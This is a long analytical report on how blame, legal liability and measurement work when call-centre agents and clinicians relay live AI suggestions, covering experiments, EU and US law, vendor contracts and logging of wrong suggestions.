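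Still, the worry is plausible, and it is a good reason to hold speakers responsible for things they can do, such as checking cards when they have time and reporting bad ones. But blaming them for errors they couldn't have detected would give them no way to improve and a motive to hide mistakes.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments on blame suggest how customers, managers and jurors will treat a speaker, though they can't settle what is fair. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an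 AI than when it was a person. This also happened when participants imagined themselves as the employee, so speakers may blame themselves too. Participants apparently thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but the result appeared in all four.

People blame the human less when the human's role is smaller. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults read about a legal decision that turned out badly. They rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 if the AI had only organised documents, 4.44 if it had drafted a recommendation the reviewer could change, and 3.87 if the reviewer had mainly checked for procedural errors. The scenarios changed several things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. A customer who hears about the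 card might think the agent was free to change it. If she doesn't know that he had three seconds, she will probably blame him too much.

Bad advice only partly excuses the person who follows it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let 633 people spend up to 20 points of their own money to fine someone who had kept money that could have gone partly to charity. They spent 5.41 points on average if the person had received no advice, about a fifth less (4.34) if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to share. Whether the advice came from GPT-4 or a human made no detectable difference to the fines. The people being fined had chosen to benefit themselves, so advice might excuse an honest mistake more.

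Listeners who know about the AI may be more forgiving. In Hohenstein and Jung's experiment (*AI as a moral crumple zone*, 2020), participants chatted with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and made the conversation succeed or fail. There were 113 participants, all students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. When the conversation failed, those using an app with AI-suggested replies held their partner less responsible and put some of the blame on the AI. This reverses Elish's pattern, because blame shifts from the human to the software. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* found that AI labels soften the reaction to cold messages but also reduce the credit for warm ones. A customer who doesn't know about the card can't make that allowance for the agent.

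Most of the mock-juror studies concern physicians. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults about a physician whose choice of cancer drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

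| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group was harsher on a physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose than on one who accepted it, though the patient came to harm either way. Rejecting that advice meant going against both the software and normal practice, so the AI's advice alone doesn't explain the low ratings. Among Americans, the gap between the two physicians' ratings shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two surveys also recruited participants through different companies.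 When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the later study found little difference in ratings between physicians who accepted the advice and those who rejected it.

Jurors are especially hard on physicians who overrule an AI that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,300 people. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the description didn't mention AI, about 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The 50% fell to about a third when participants were told how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear.

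Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up with 282 people, in which the radiologist always overruled a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the warning. That share fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before the warning, although the extra reading did not help the patient.

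These judgements have some logic, because a correct warning gives the physician a reason to look again and strengthens the knowledge premise. But if jurors punish a wrong rejection more than a wrong acceptance, an unsure speaker has a reason to follow the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, argues that radiologists already face this incentive. The incentive would weaken the check that a human relay is supposed to provide. These were hypothetical cases about physicians, and nobody seems to have run a similar study on call-centre agents.

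### What workers and unions say

Physicians tend to expect to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist, who imagined a patient's suicide after a doctor had trusted the machine, said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others were unsure whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome with AI, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

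Experience can reduce the fear of disagreeing with AI. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service were wary of contradicting software that assessed chest X-rays but soon became comfortable overruling it. They had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked.

Call-centre agents usually have less freedom. *Making call center jobs better*, a survey of 2,100 unionised US workers, describes an industry known for electronic monitoring, tightly controlled schedules and intense pressure to perform. NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing* reports the union's claim that AI tools now automate performance evaluations as well as frontline tasks. An agent may therefore worry that the software will mark him down for ignoring its suggestion,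 though the testimony documents no such case.

Workers may also be afraid to complain. In *The Price Workers Pay for Speaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, the union CWA alleges that the call-centre company Concentrix illegally fired two workers who had spoken out about conditions. In South Korea, 63.1% of call-centre workers in one survey had experienced customer complaints related to their workplace's AI systems (Lee, 2026, *S. Korea*). Those systems may include chatbots, but the agents were still taking complaints about technology they probably hadn't chosen. Unions have an interest in stressing such problems, and we still lack a count of how often employers discipline agents for repeating a wrong suggestion.

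### Dividing responsibility by fault

A fairer approach than blaming whoever spoke is to ask who could have prevented each fault with reasonable effort.

| Fault | Who could best have prevented it | When the speaker shares the blame |
|---|---|---|
| A help article is out of date | Employer | The speaker knew the new rule and had time to use it |
| The model invents a fee | Vendor, and the employer if it skipped testing | The card showed that no document supported the fee |
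| The card hides its source or date | Vendor, or the employer if it chose that setting | The speaker had another quick way to check |
| Targets leave too little time to check | Employer | The speaker skipped a check on an obviously serious decision |
| Most alerts are false | Whoever set the threshold | The caller also described clear signs of an emergency |
| The speaker misreads a correct card | Speaker | Always, though less if the card was confusing |

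In the refund call, most of the blame belongs to the employer, which changed the rule and left the old article in place for two months. The vendor deserves some if its card gave no date, and the agent deserves a little for ignoring his doubt. The physician who approves a dangerous draft deserves much more blame than the agent, because she has the time and knowledge to correct it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can predict the machine's behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it. The refund call has no such gap, because a person could have corrected the article. An invented fee comes closer to one, because nobody could have predicted that particular sentence. But a vendor that knows its model sometimes invents facts can foresee that some will reach customers, and the employer can decide whether to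 accept that risk.

The speaker doesn't have to be the one in control. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use has to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. In a call centre, that person could be the manager who decides which articles the tool searches. Having a human read out the answer doesn't satisfy either condition.

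Dividing responsibility this way has weaknesses. Several people could often have prevented the same fault, and each can blame the others. Two people who both ignore a known error can each be fully at fault, but someone still has to pay any refund or compensation. People can also dispute what counts as "reasonable effort". The shop could have prevented the error by having someone reread every article each morning, and people will disagree about how much less is enough.

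The biggest practical problem in applying the table is getting evidence of what the card said, where it came from and how long the agent had to answer. The employer usually holds the records, and they may show that the employer was at fault. If the employer didn't keep a record of the card, the agent's only evidence that he read "45 days" from the screen is his own word.

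## What the law asks of the speaker, the employer and the vendor

The customer with the headphones can complain without knowing about the card. Someone speaking for the shop told her something false about its refunds, and in most legal systems the shop will be responsible for that. The card matters later, when the shop, the vendor and perhaps the agent dispute who bears the cost. The best-known lawsuits over these tools concern whether callers agreed to let software listen in. No court appears to have ruled yet on a wrong live suggestion, so lawyers have to apply older rules, and some of the answers are uncertain.

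### The employer answers for its staff

Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Telling customers about refunds is part of a support agent's work, so the shop would be liable for his carelessness whether he read out a wrong card or ignored a correct one. If he works for an outside contractor, as many call-centre agents do, his statements can still bind the shop, because it presented him to customers as its representative.

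The customer may not be able to recover much. She bought the headphones 35 days before the call, when the return window was already 30 days, so a correct answer would not have got her a refund either. If she sues over a careless statement, a court will usually compare her position with where she would be if the agent had told her the truth. The difference may be only the cost of posting the headphones. She would have a much better claim if she had called on day 28, heard "45 days" and waited another week, because the error would then have cost her the refund.

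She could also argue that the agent extended the window for her. In the US, a buyer and a seller can change a contract of sale without any new payment. But the shop would reply that the agent was describing its policy and did not intend to change it.

European consumer law is stricter about the statement itself. In a 2015 case, the cable company UPC had given a Hungarian subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period, so he cancelled on the wrong day and paid for two services at once. The EU Court of Justice held that giving him the wrong date was a misleading commercial practice, even though the company had made an honest mistake, only one customer was affected, and he could have found the right date himself. A wrong answer about a refund looks very similar. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still leaves EU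 consumer protection law in place.

The agent's practical risk is discipline at work rather than liability to the customer. In England, an employee is personally liable for a careless statement of this kind only if he took personal responsibility for it, and reading out company policy hardly counts as that. In Germany, labour courts don't let employers recover losses from workers who were only slightly careless.

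### When a chatbot gave the answer itself

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the closest well-known case. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets, applied, and learned that the airline did not give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

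Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The customer, Moffatt, won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts.

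Moffatt bought the tickets because of the wrong answer, which makes Moffatt's position stronger than the refund customer's in that one respect. Otherwise the refund customer's position is at least as good, because no one can claim that a human agent is separate from the shop he speaks for.

The reasoning in *Moffatt* may matter most when the speaker did nothing wrong. An employer is vicariously liable for carelessness only if an employee was careless, and the new colleague who had never heard of the 30-day rule and read out the card in good faith probably was not. The customer would then have to show that the shop itself was careless, as Moffatt did with the company he sued. Leaving an article uncorrected for two months is good evidence of that, so the shop can't easily escape liability by proving that its employee had every reason to trust the tool.

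### Clinicians have duties of their own

A clinician personally owes the patient a duty of care. Her employer is usually liable as well, but the patient can still sue her, and a licensing board can restrict her practice. Courts compare her with a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field. Under that standard, neither following nor overruling the software determines by itself whether she was negligent. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US licensing boards, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

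The standard is awkward to apply to errors that most doctors would miss, such as those in Biro and colleagues' simulation of AI-drafted replies. English courts generally don't find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. This rule probably wouldn't help a doctor who missed such an error, because other doctors could make the same slip without considering it acceptable.

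Vendors may have a defence in medicine that they lack in a call centre. Many US courts hold that a drug or device maker who properly warns the doctor does not also have to warn the patient, a rule called the learned intermediary doctrine. A software vendor could argue that a warning on the clinician's screen is enough. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed if the clinician had only seconds to read the suggestion.

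US discrimination law also gives clinics a duty that applies even if no one was careless in a particular visit. A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". These include any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so the rule covers live suggestions about diagnosis or treatment. From May 1, 2025, providers had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

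The rule fits older risk calculators better than language models, because a clinic can read through a calculator's list of inputs. A language model receives a transcript, and a patient's age or origin can influence the suggestion without appearing in a labelled field. Transcription can also fail more often for some accents, as the power-grid agents found, and patients with those accents would then get worse suggestions. The clinic still has a duty when a clinician relays the advice, because the rule concerns tools that support human decisions.

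### When a human in the middle counts

Some laws apply only when a machine acts without a person, which gives companies a reason to involve one. Two disputes show how regulators and judges have responded, though neither involved live suggestions.

The first concerned soundboard calls, in which a telemarketer presses buttons to play recorded clips and may never speak in his own voice. US rules ban most recorded sales calls unless the recipient has agreed in writing. In 2009, staff at the Federal Trade Commission advised that soundboard calls fell outside the ban because a live person controlled each conversation. By 2016, they had evidence that agents were running several calls at once, and people had complained of getting no sensible reply. The staff withdrew the advice and refused to make an exception for agents who handled one call at a time, because the person called would still hear a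 recording.

An industry association sued, but in 2018 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the staff's letter was not a final decision by the Commission. The court did not decide whether the staff were right. A federal trial court in Oklahoma and the Federal Communications Commission later reached the same conclusion as the staff under a separate telephone law.

A support agent who reads a card aloud is in a different position, because the customer hears the agent's own voice and the agent can say anything he likes. Besides, these rules concern outgoing calls, and the customer with the headphones called the shop. But a sales tool that let the agent press a button to have a synthetic voice speak the suggestion would be very close to a soundboard, and the Federal Communications Commission decided in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the telephone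 law. Having an employee operate the tool would probably not exempt the company from the rules.

The second dispute began when a German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

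The refund card is unlikely to come under Article 22, since having 30 rather than 45 days to return headphones hardly affects anyone's life significantly. A card that reads "not eligible for a payment plan" on a bank call agent's screen might. The bank would argue that its agent was involved in the decision. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is likewise whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement".

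Neither the Court nor the guidance gives a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. How often an employer's agents reject suggestions is weak evidence against over-reliance, because they could be rejecting them at random. Better evidence would be that they reject wrong suggestions much more often than right ones. The health workers in Nigeria would struggle to show this, even though they rejected most of the advice.

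Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that gives suggestions without sources would have trouble meeting this condition.

### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

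The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued in May for consultation, explain that classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends for the system. A person's involvement doesn't change that purpose, so it makes almost no difference to the classification.

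A vendor can claim an exemption if the tool doesn't profile people and only performs a narrow or preparatory task or improves work a person has already completed. Requiring human approval is not enough by itself to qualify. A vendor therefore has a stronger case for a checker that tidies up a finished decision than for a card that appears before the speaker has decided.

| Tool | Likely classification |
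|---|---|
| Refund card that only the agent sees | Not high-risk |
| The same tool, if it also rates agents for their manager | High-risk, as a system for evaluating workers |
| Alert that helps an emergency call-taker judge how serious a call is | High-risk |
| Transcript of an emergency call with keywords picked out | Not high-risk |
| Card that assesses whether a caller qualifies for credit or public benefits | High-risk, unless an exemption applies |
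| Checker for clinicians | High-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it |

The emergency examples come almost directly from the draft. One describes software that transcribes calls live, compares them with past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency, which fairly describes the Copenhagen system. The Commission considers such software high-risk because it helps to classify the call, although the call-taker still decides. Software that picks out keywords without judging severity is not high-risk. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, since a transcript that highlights "not breathing" already gives the call-taker a strong hint about severity.

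The two rows about the refund tool show how an employer can change a tool's legal status without changing its suggestions. Under the draft, software that flags possible mistakes only to the worker is not high-risk, as long as its design doesn't pressure workers to produce more. If it also reports those flags to a manager, it may become a system for monitoring performance. Many call-centre products sell both functions together, so the performance-monitoring category will probably cover more live-suggestion tools than any other. A vendor can try to avoid that category by separating the two functions, but the Commission warns that it will assess a split system as a whole if the parts jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

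### Oversight duties that nobody has to meet yet

For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility for oversight between the vendor and the employer. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the vendor to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

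Article 26 sets out the employer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary, lists competent human oversight, use according to the instructions, monitoring, control of input data, and keeping logs for at least six months. Employers must also notify affected workers and their representatives. The people who oversee the system need competence, training, authority and "necessary support". The list doesn't mention time, and an agent with three seconds to answer could be well trained and fully authorised but still unable to check anything. A regulator could reasonably decide, though, that support includes enough time to do the job.

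The speaker has no separate duties as a deployer. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not themselves deployers. A regulator that found the oversight inadequate would pursue the employer or the vendor, which makes sense because they design the screen and set the targets.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude, according to the abstract of *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and they question how anyone will enforce a duty to be aware of it. The trial in Pakistan supports them, since flawed recommendations misled even physicians trained to question AI output. A vendor could comply by adding a warning to the manual without lowering the pass-through rate. A duty to measure how often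 overseers catch planted errors would be easier to enforce and would provide better evidence about safety.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses in the table, but vendors were still waiting for technical standards showing how to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date to December 2, 2027, for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as emergency calls and worker evaluation. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the first standard for high-risk systems came out that month and that the rest were still in development.

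If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A public emergency service could therefore use an alert tool it bought in 2026 for more than three years before the oversight rules applied. A private call centre could in principle use an unchanged tool indefinitely without the rules ever applying, although vendors of language-model products rarely leave them unchanged for long. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

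For every tool, including the refund card, vendors and employers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Before the July amendments softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Now they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Product liability from December 9, 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for a patient harmed by a wrong suggestion to sue the vendor directly. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to show that the vendor was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while older ones remain under the 1985 rules.

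The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the customer with the headphones cannot claim under it. A patient who takes the wrong dose because a clinician relayed it might be able to claim.

In that case, the vendor can't reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that the clinician should have caught the error, because under the directive a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the liability of the company behind a defective product. The vendor can't exclude that liability by contract either. It can try to recover some of what it pays from the clinic afterwards.

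One difficulty for the patient is that a wrong suggestion may not count as a defect. In 2021, the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and unrelated to the paper as a physical object. The new directive also excludes mere information. A vendor could therefore argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong. That argument seems strong if the clinic loaded an outdated guideline. It is weaker if the model invented a dose, because the software is meant to produce reliable text. Courts have not yet ruled on this argument.

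Causation is also difficult to prove. Doctors and software often make the same mistake independently, as in the Spanish consultations, so a vendor can argue that the clinician would have been wrong anyway. In technically complex cases, the directive lets courts presume a causal link if the patient shows that one is likely. It also lets them order the vendor to disclose evidence. But normally nobody records the most useful evidence, which would be what the clinician thought before the suggestion appeared.

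A separate AI Liability Directive would have eased claims for carelessness, including those against employers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What vendor contracts say about errors

A contract between the employer and the vendor determines how they share a loss, but it can't take away a customer's claim against the employer. Standard terms from AI companies mostly make the buyer responsible for wrong answers. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025, for example, make the buyer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose and where human review is needed. They also require the buyer to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently.

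A vendor's notice telling agents to check every factual statement independently nearly defeats the purpose of live suggestions, because the checking would take up most of the time the tool saves. If the shop puts the notice in its training slides and then sets a target for short calls, it has passed on the warning without giving agents the means to follow it. The notice might protect the vendor in a dispute with the shop, but it should do little for the shop in a dispute with the customer, who never saw it.

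Most business software contracts also cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose the shop pays $40,000 a year, and 280 customers hear a false refund window that the model generated. If the shop honours them all at $150 each, it spends $42,000. It could recover at most $40,000, and possibly nothing if the contract excludes any promise of accuracy. In the actual refund call, the shop's own article was wrong, so the shop would have no claim. Large vendors have advertised promises to cover customers' legal costs, but those promises mainly concern copyright and probably would not cover a wrong refund window.

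A big employer can negotiate its contract, and the useful clauses for a live-suggestion tool would require the vendor to show sources and dates, keep a copy of each card, and give notice before it changes the model. In Europe, the vendor of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with any company that supplies it with a model or other component, covering the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the law. Some free and open-source components are exempt. The July amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

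### Telling the listener that AI is involved

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required vendors to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply when a person relays the AI's output. The European Commission's (2026) final guidelines on the article give customer service staff who use AI assistance tools as an example of indirect interaction, so Article 50 doesn't require the shop to tell the customer about the card.

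To prevent abuse, the Commission also says that companies must still disclose the AI even if a human could step in. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, it must label the AI replies unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main people in the conversation. A support agent who reads a suggestion, changes a date and sends it clearly meets that condition, but one who sends suggestions with a single click in three chats at once may not. The guidelines set no minimum reading time, and national authorities will have to work out what "properly" means. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

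A second duty does cover AI that only advises. Once the high-risk rules apply, employers who use listed high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell those people that they are doing so. A caller whose bank uses AI to help assess her creditworthiness would get a notice, but the headphones customer would not. The duty could also cover emergency calls, where a spoken notice would delay help for a patient in cardiac arrest. A general public notice would make more sense, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the duty.

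US states differ on when patients must be told that AI was used. A 2024 California law requires health facilities to add a disclaimer to messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption applies even if the reviewer misses an error, so a flawed draft that a doctor approved would reach the patient without a disclaimer. Texas went further in 2025 by requiring practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on a patient's records. That duty applies even if the patient hears only the doctor.

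A 2025 Illinois law bars therapists from letting AI communicate with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or produce treatment recommendations without the therapist's review and approval. Therapists may use AI for supporting tasks, but they need written consent if it records or transcribes the session. The law does not clearly address a tool that suggests replies to a therapist during a session. The AI isn't talking to the client, but a therapist who repeats its sentence a second later has barely reviewed it.

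For ordinary customer service, the main US proposal is the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service calls. Whether it covers AI that only prompts the agent would depend on the final wording and how regulators interpret it. General consumer law already limits what a prompted agent can say. If a customer asks whether a computer is giving the agent his answers and the agent says no, the agent has made a false statement of his own, and the employer may be liable for that too.

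## What to record, measure and test

Suppose the customer with the headphones complains that an agent promised her 45 days. To find the cause, the shop needs to know which words the software recognized, which document it used, what it suggested and when, whether the agent saw the suggestion, what he said, and what happened afterwards. A recording of the call would not show all of this.

### The refund call in a log

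A useful log of the call might look like this, with times counted from the end of the customer's question.

| Time | Entry | What the shop can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Transcript: "I bought them 35 days ago. Can I get a refund?" | The software heard her correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The search finds the article "Returns", dated 14 months earlier | The article is relevant but older than the current policy |
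| 2.8 seconds | The model writes "Yes, the shop refunds purchases for 45 days." | The model repeated the article and invented nothing |
| 3.1 seconds | The card appears, with the suggestion panel open | The agent could have seen it |
| 5.5 seconds | Agent: "Yes, you've got 45 days." | He answered without looking anything up |
| 12 days | The shop refuses the refund and the customer complains | The error did harm, and the shop can trace it to this call |

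The cause is the outdated article. Different entries would have pointed to a different cause. If the article had said 30 days and the card 45, the model would have made up the figure. If the card had appeared eight seconds after the question, the mistake would have been the agent's own, because he had already answered by then.

The log has to include the article's text as it was that day. If it has only a link and the article has since been corrected, an investigator will find a correct article next to a wrong card and blame the model. Carter recommends a kind of flight recorder that lets an employer replay the whole chain, from the model's instructions to the outcome for the customer. But a language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and the vendor may have replaced it by then, so the employer should keep the original card too.

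Cisco's contact-centre software already records much of this. For each conversation, it stores the transcript, each suggestion with the question that prompted it, the articles it was based on, and any actions that followed. It also stores the corrections agents made to a form before approving an action. Managers can search for conversations in which an agent voted down a suggestion. A separate history shows who changed the assistant's settings and when.

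Cisco lists no field to record whether an agent said a suggestion aloud. Agents can also minimise the panel while the assistant keeps working, so a log could include cards that nobody saw. Some of Penda's early red alerts may also have gone unseen.

### Why phone calls are harder to log than chats

In a chat, a click usually shows that the agent used a suggestion, but on the phone the employer has to infer this by comparing the suggestion with what the agent said next. Software can search the agent's next few sentences for the key claim, such as "45 days". It will miss an agent who says "a month and a half" and may miss one who just says "yes, that's fine". If the transcript is wrong, the comparison will be wrong too.

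Even a fairly good matching program makes mistakes that matter to individual agents. Suppose agents say 300 of 1,000 cards aloud. The program detects 90% of those but also flags 10% of the other 700, so it reports 340 uses. That is close enough for a monthly average. But agents never said 70 of those 340 cards, so a manager who picks one flagged call to discuss with an agent has about a one-in-five chance of being wrong. People should listen to a sample of calls to find out how often the program is wrong, and anyone who plans to criticise an agent should listen to the call first.

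A match also doesn't prove that the card influenced the agent. If the agent answers before the card appears, the answer can't have come from the card. Proving influence is harder. Even hiding the cards in randomly chosen calls, as in the Spanish consultations, shows only their average effect across calls.

### How the usual measures mislead

Most employers will look first at the figures their software reports automatically. Each of these can look good for a bad reason.

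| Result | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High adherence | The suggestions are good | Agents have stopped checking them |
| Few edits | The wording needs no changes | Agents send it unread |
| Quick acceptance | Agents already know the answer | Agents don't read the card |
| High ratings | Customers got the help they needed | Customers liked an answer that was wrong |
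| Few repeat contacts | The problems are solved | Customers gave up, or will come back later |
| Few complaints | There are few errors | Customers haven't discovered the errors |

Adherence, the share of suggestions a team uses, is the easiest measure to misread. For example, two teams each see 900 right suggestions and 100 wrong ones. The first team uses 720 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The second uses 666 of the right ones and 74 of the wrong ones. Both have an adherence of 74%, but the second team passes on nearly four times as many errors because it uses wrong suggestions at the same rate as right ones.

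A high edit rate can be just as misleading, since many edits only change the tone. It helps to keep a separate count of edits that change a number, date, condition or decision.

Time to accept is informative mainly when it is very short. The refund card has eight words, which take about two seconds to read, so an agent who sends it after half a second hasn't read all of it. A longer time doesn't prove that he read the card, because he may have been reading another customer's message.

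Cisco's report tracks handling time, transfers, customer satisfaction and problems solved at first contact for conversations in which agents used the assistant. Comparing these figures with those from other conversations would make the assistant look less effective than it is if agents mostly use it for hard cases, and more effective if they mostly use it for easy ones.

Ratings and repeat contacts have the flaws seen in the Alibaba trials, where they did not always move together. Complaints are better evidence that something went wrong, but they arrive late, and some come from people angry about a correct refusal. They are much more useful if someone links each one to the original conversation and checks what the card said.

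### Estimating the two rates that matter

The pass-through rate and the correct-use rate measure filtering directly, but somebody has to decide which suggestions were right. An employer can have experts review a random sample of all the suggestions agents saw. Sampling from complaints would make the pass-through rate appear close to 100%, because people mostly complain about errors that got through.

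The experts should judge each suggestion before they learn what the agent did with it. Otherwise they may judge a suggestion wrong because a good agent rejected it. Someone should then check whether the agent passed the content on fully, partly or not at all. Partial use needs its own category because it was so common in the Kenyan trial.

If the experts find 100 wrong suggestions among 1,000 and agents passed on 20 of them, the pass-through rate is 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points. If agents used 720 of the 900 correct ones, the correct-use rate is 80%, give or take about 3 points. The pass-through rate is less certain because there are fewer wrong suggestions to count. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, the experts would have to review about 5,000 to find 100.

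To save work, they can review a larger share of the suggestions on risky topics, but then they have to weight the results. Suppose the tool shows 2,000 refund cards and 8,000 other cards a week, and experts review 500 of each. They find 75 wrong refund cards, of which agents passed on 30, and 10 other wrong cards, of which agents passed on 8. Simply adding these up gives 38 out of 85, or 45%. But each reviewed refund card stands for 4 cards and each of the others stands for 16, so the estimate should be:

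(30 × 4 + 8 × 16) ÷ (75 × 4 + 10 × 16) = 248 ÷ 460, or 54%

More than half of the errors in that estimate come from just eight reviewed cards, so the employer should review more cards on ordinary topics before relying on it.

Even a few expert mistakes can greatly distort the measured pass-through rate. If experts misjudge 5% of the right suggestions and 5% of the wrong ones in the earlier example of 1,000, they label 95 of the 100 wrong suggestions as wrong, but also 45 of the 900 right ones. Agents passed on 19 of those 95 (20%) and 36 of those 45 (80%), so the measured rate is 55 out of 140, or 39%, about double the true rate of 20%. Reviewers in Kenya and Nigeria disagreed with each other, so two experts should judge each suggestion independently and then settle any differences by consulting the policy.

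### Planted errors in practice calls

An employer can avoid most of this uncertainty by planting errors in some of the suggestions during a practice call. A colleague or an actor plays the customer while the agent works with the usual screen, and the organisers count how many of the planted errors the agent passes on.

If agents pass on 40 of 100 planted errors, the estimated pass-through rate is 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 0.049. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

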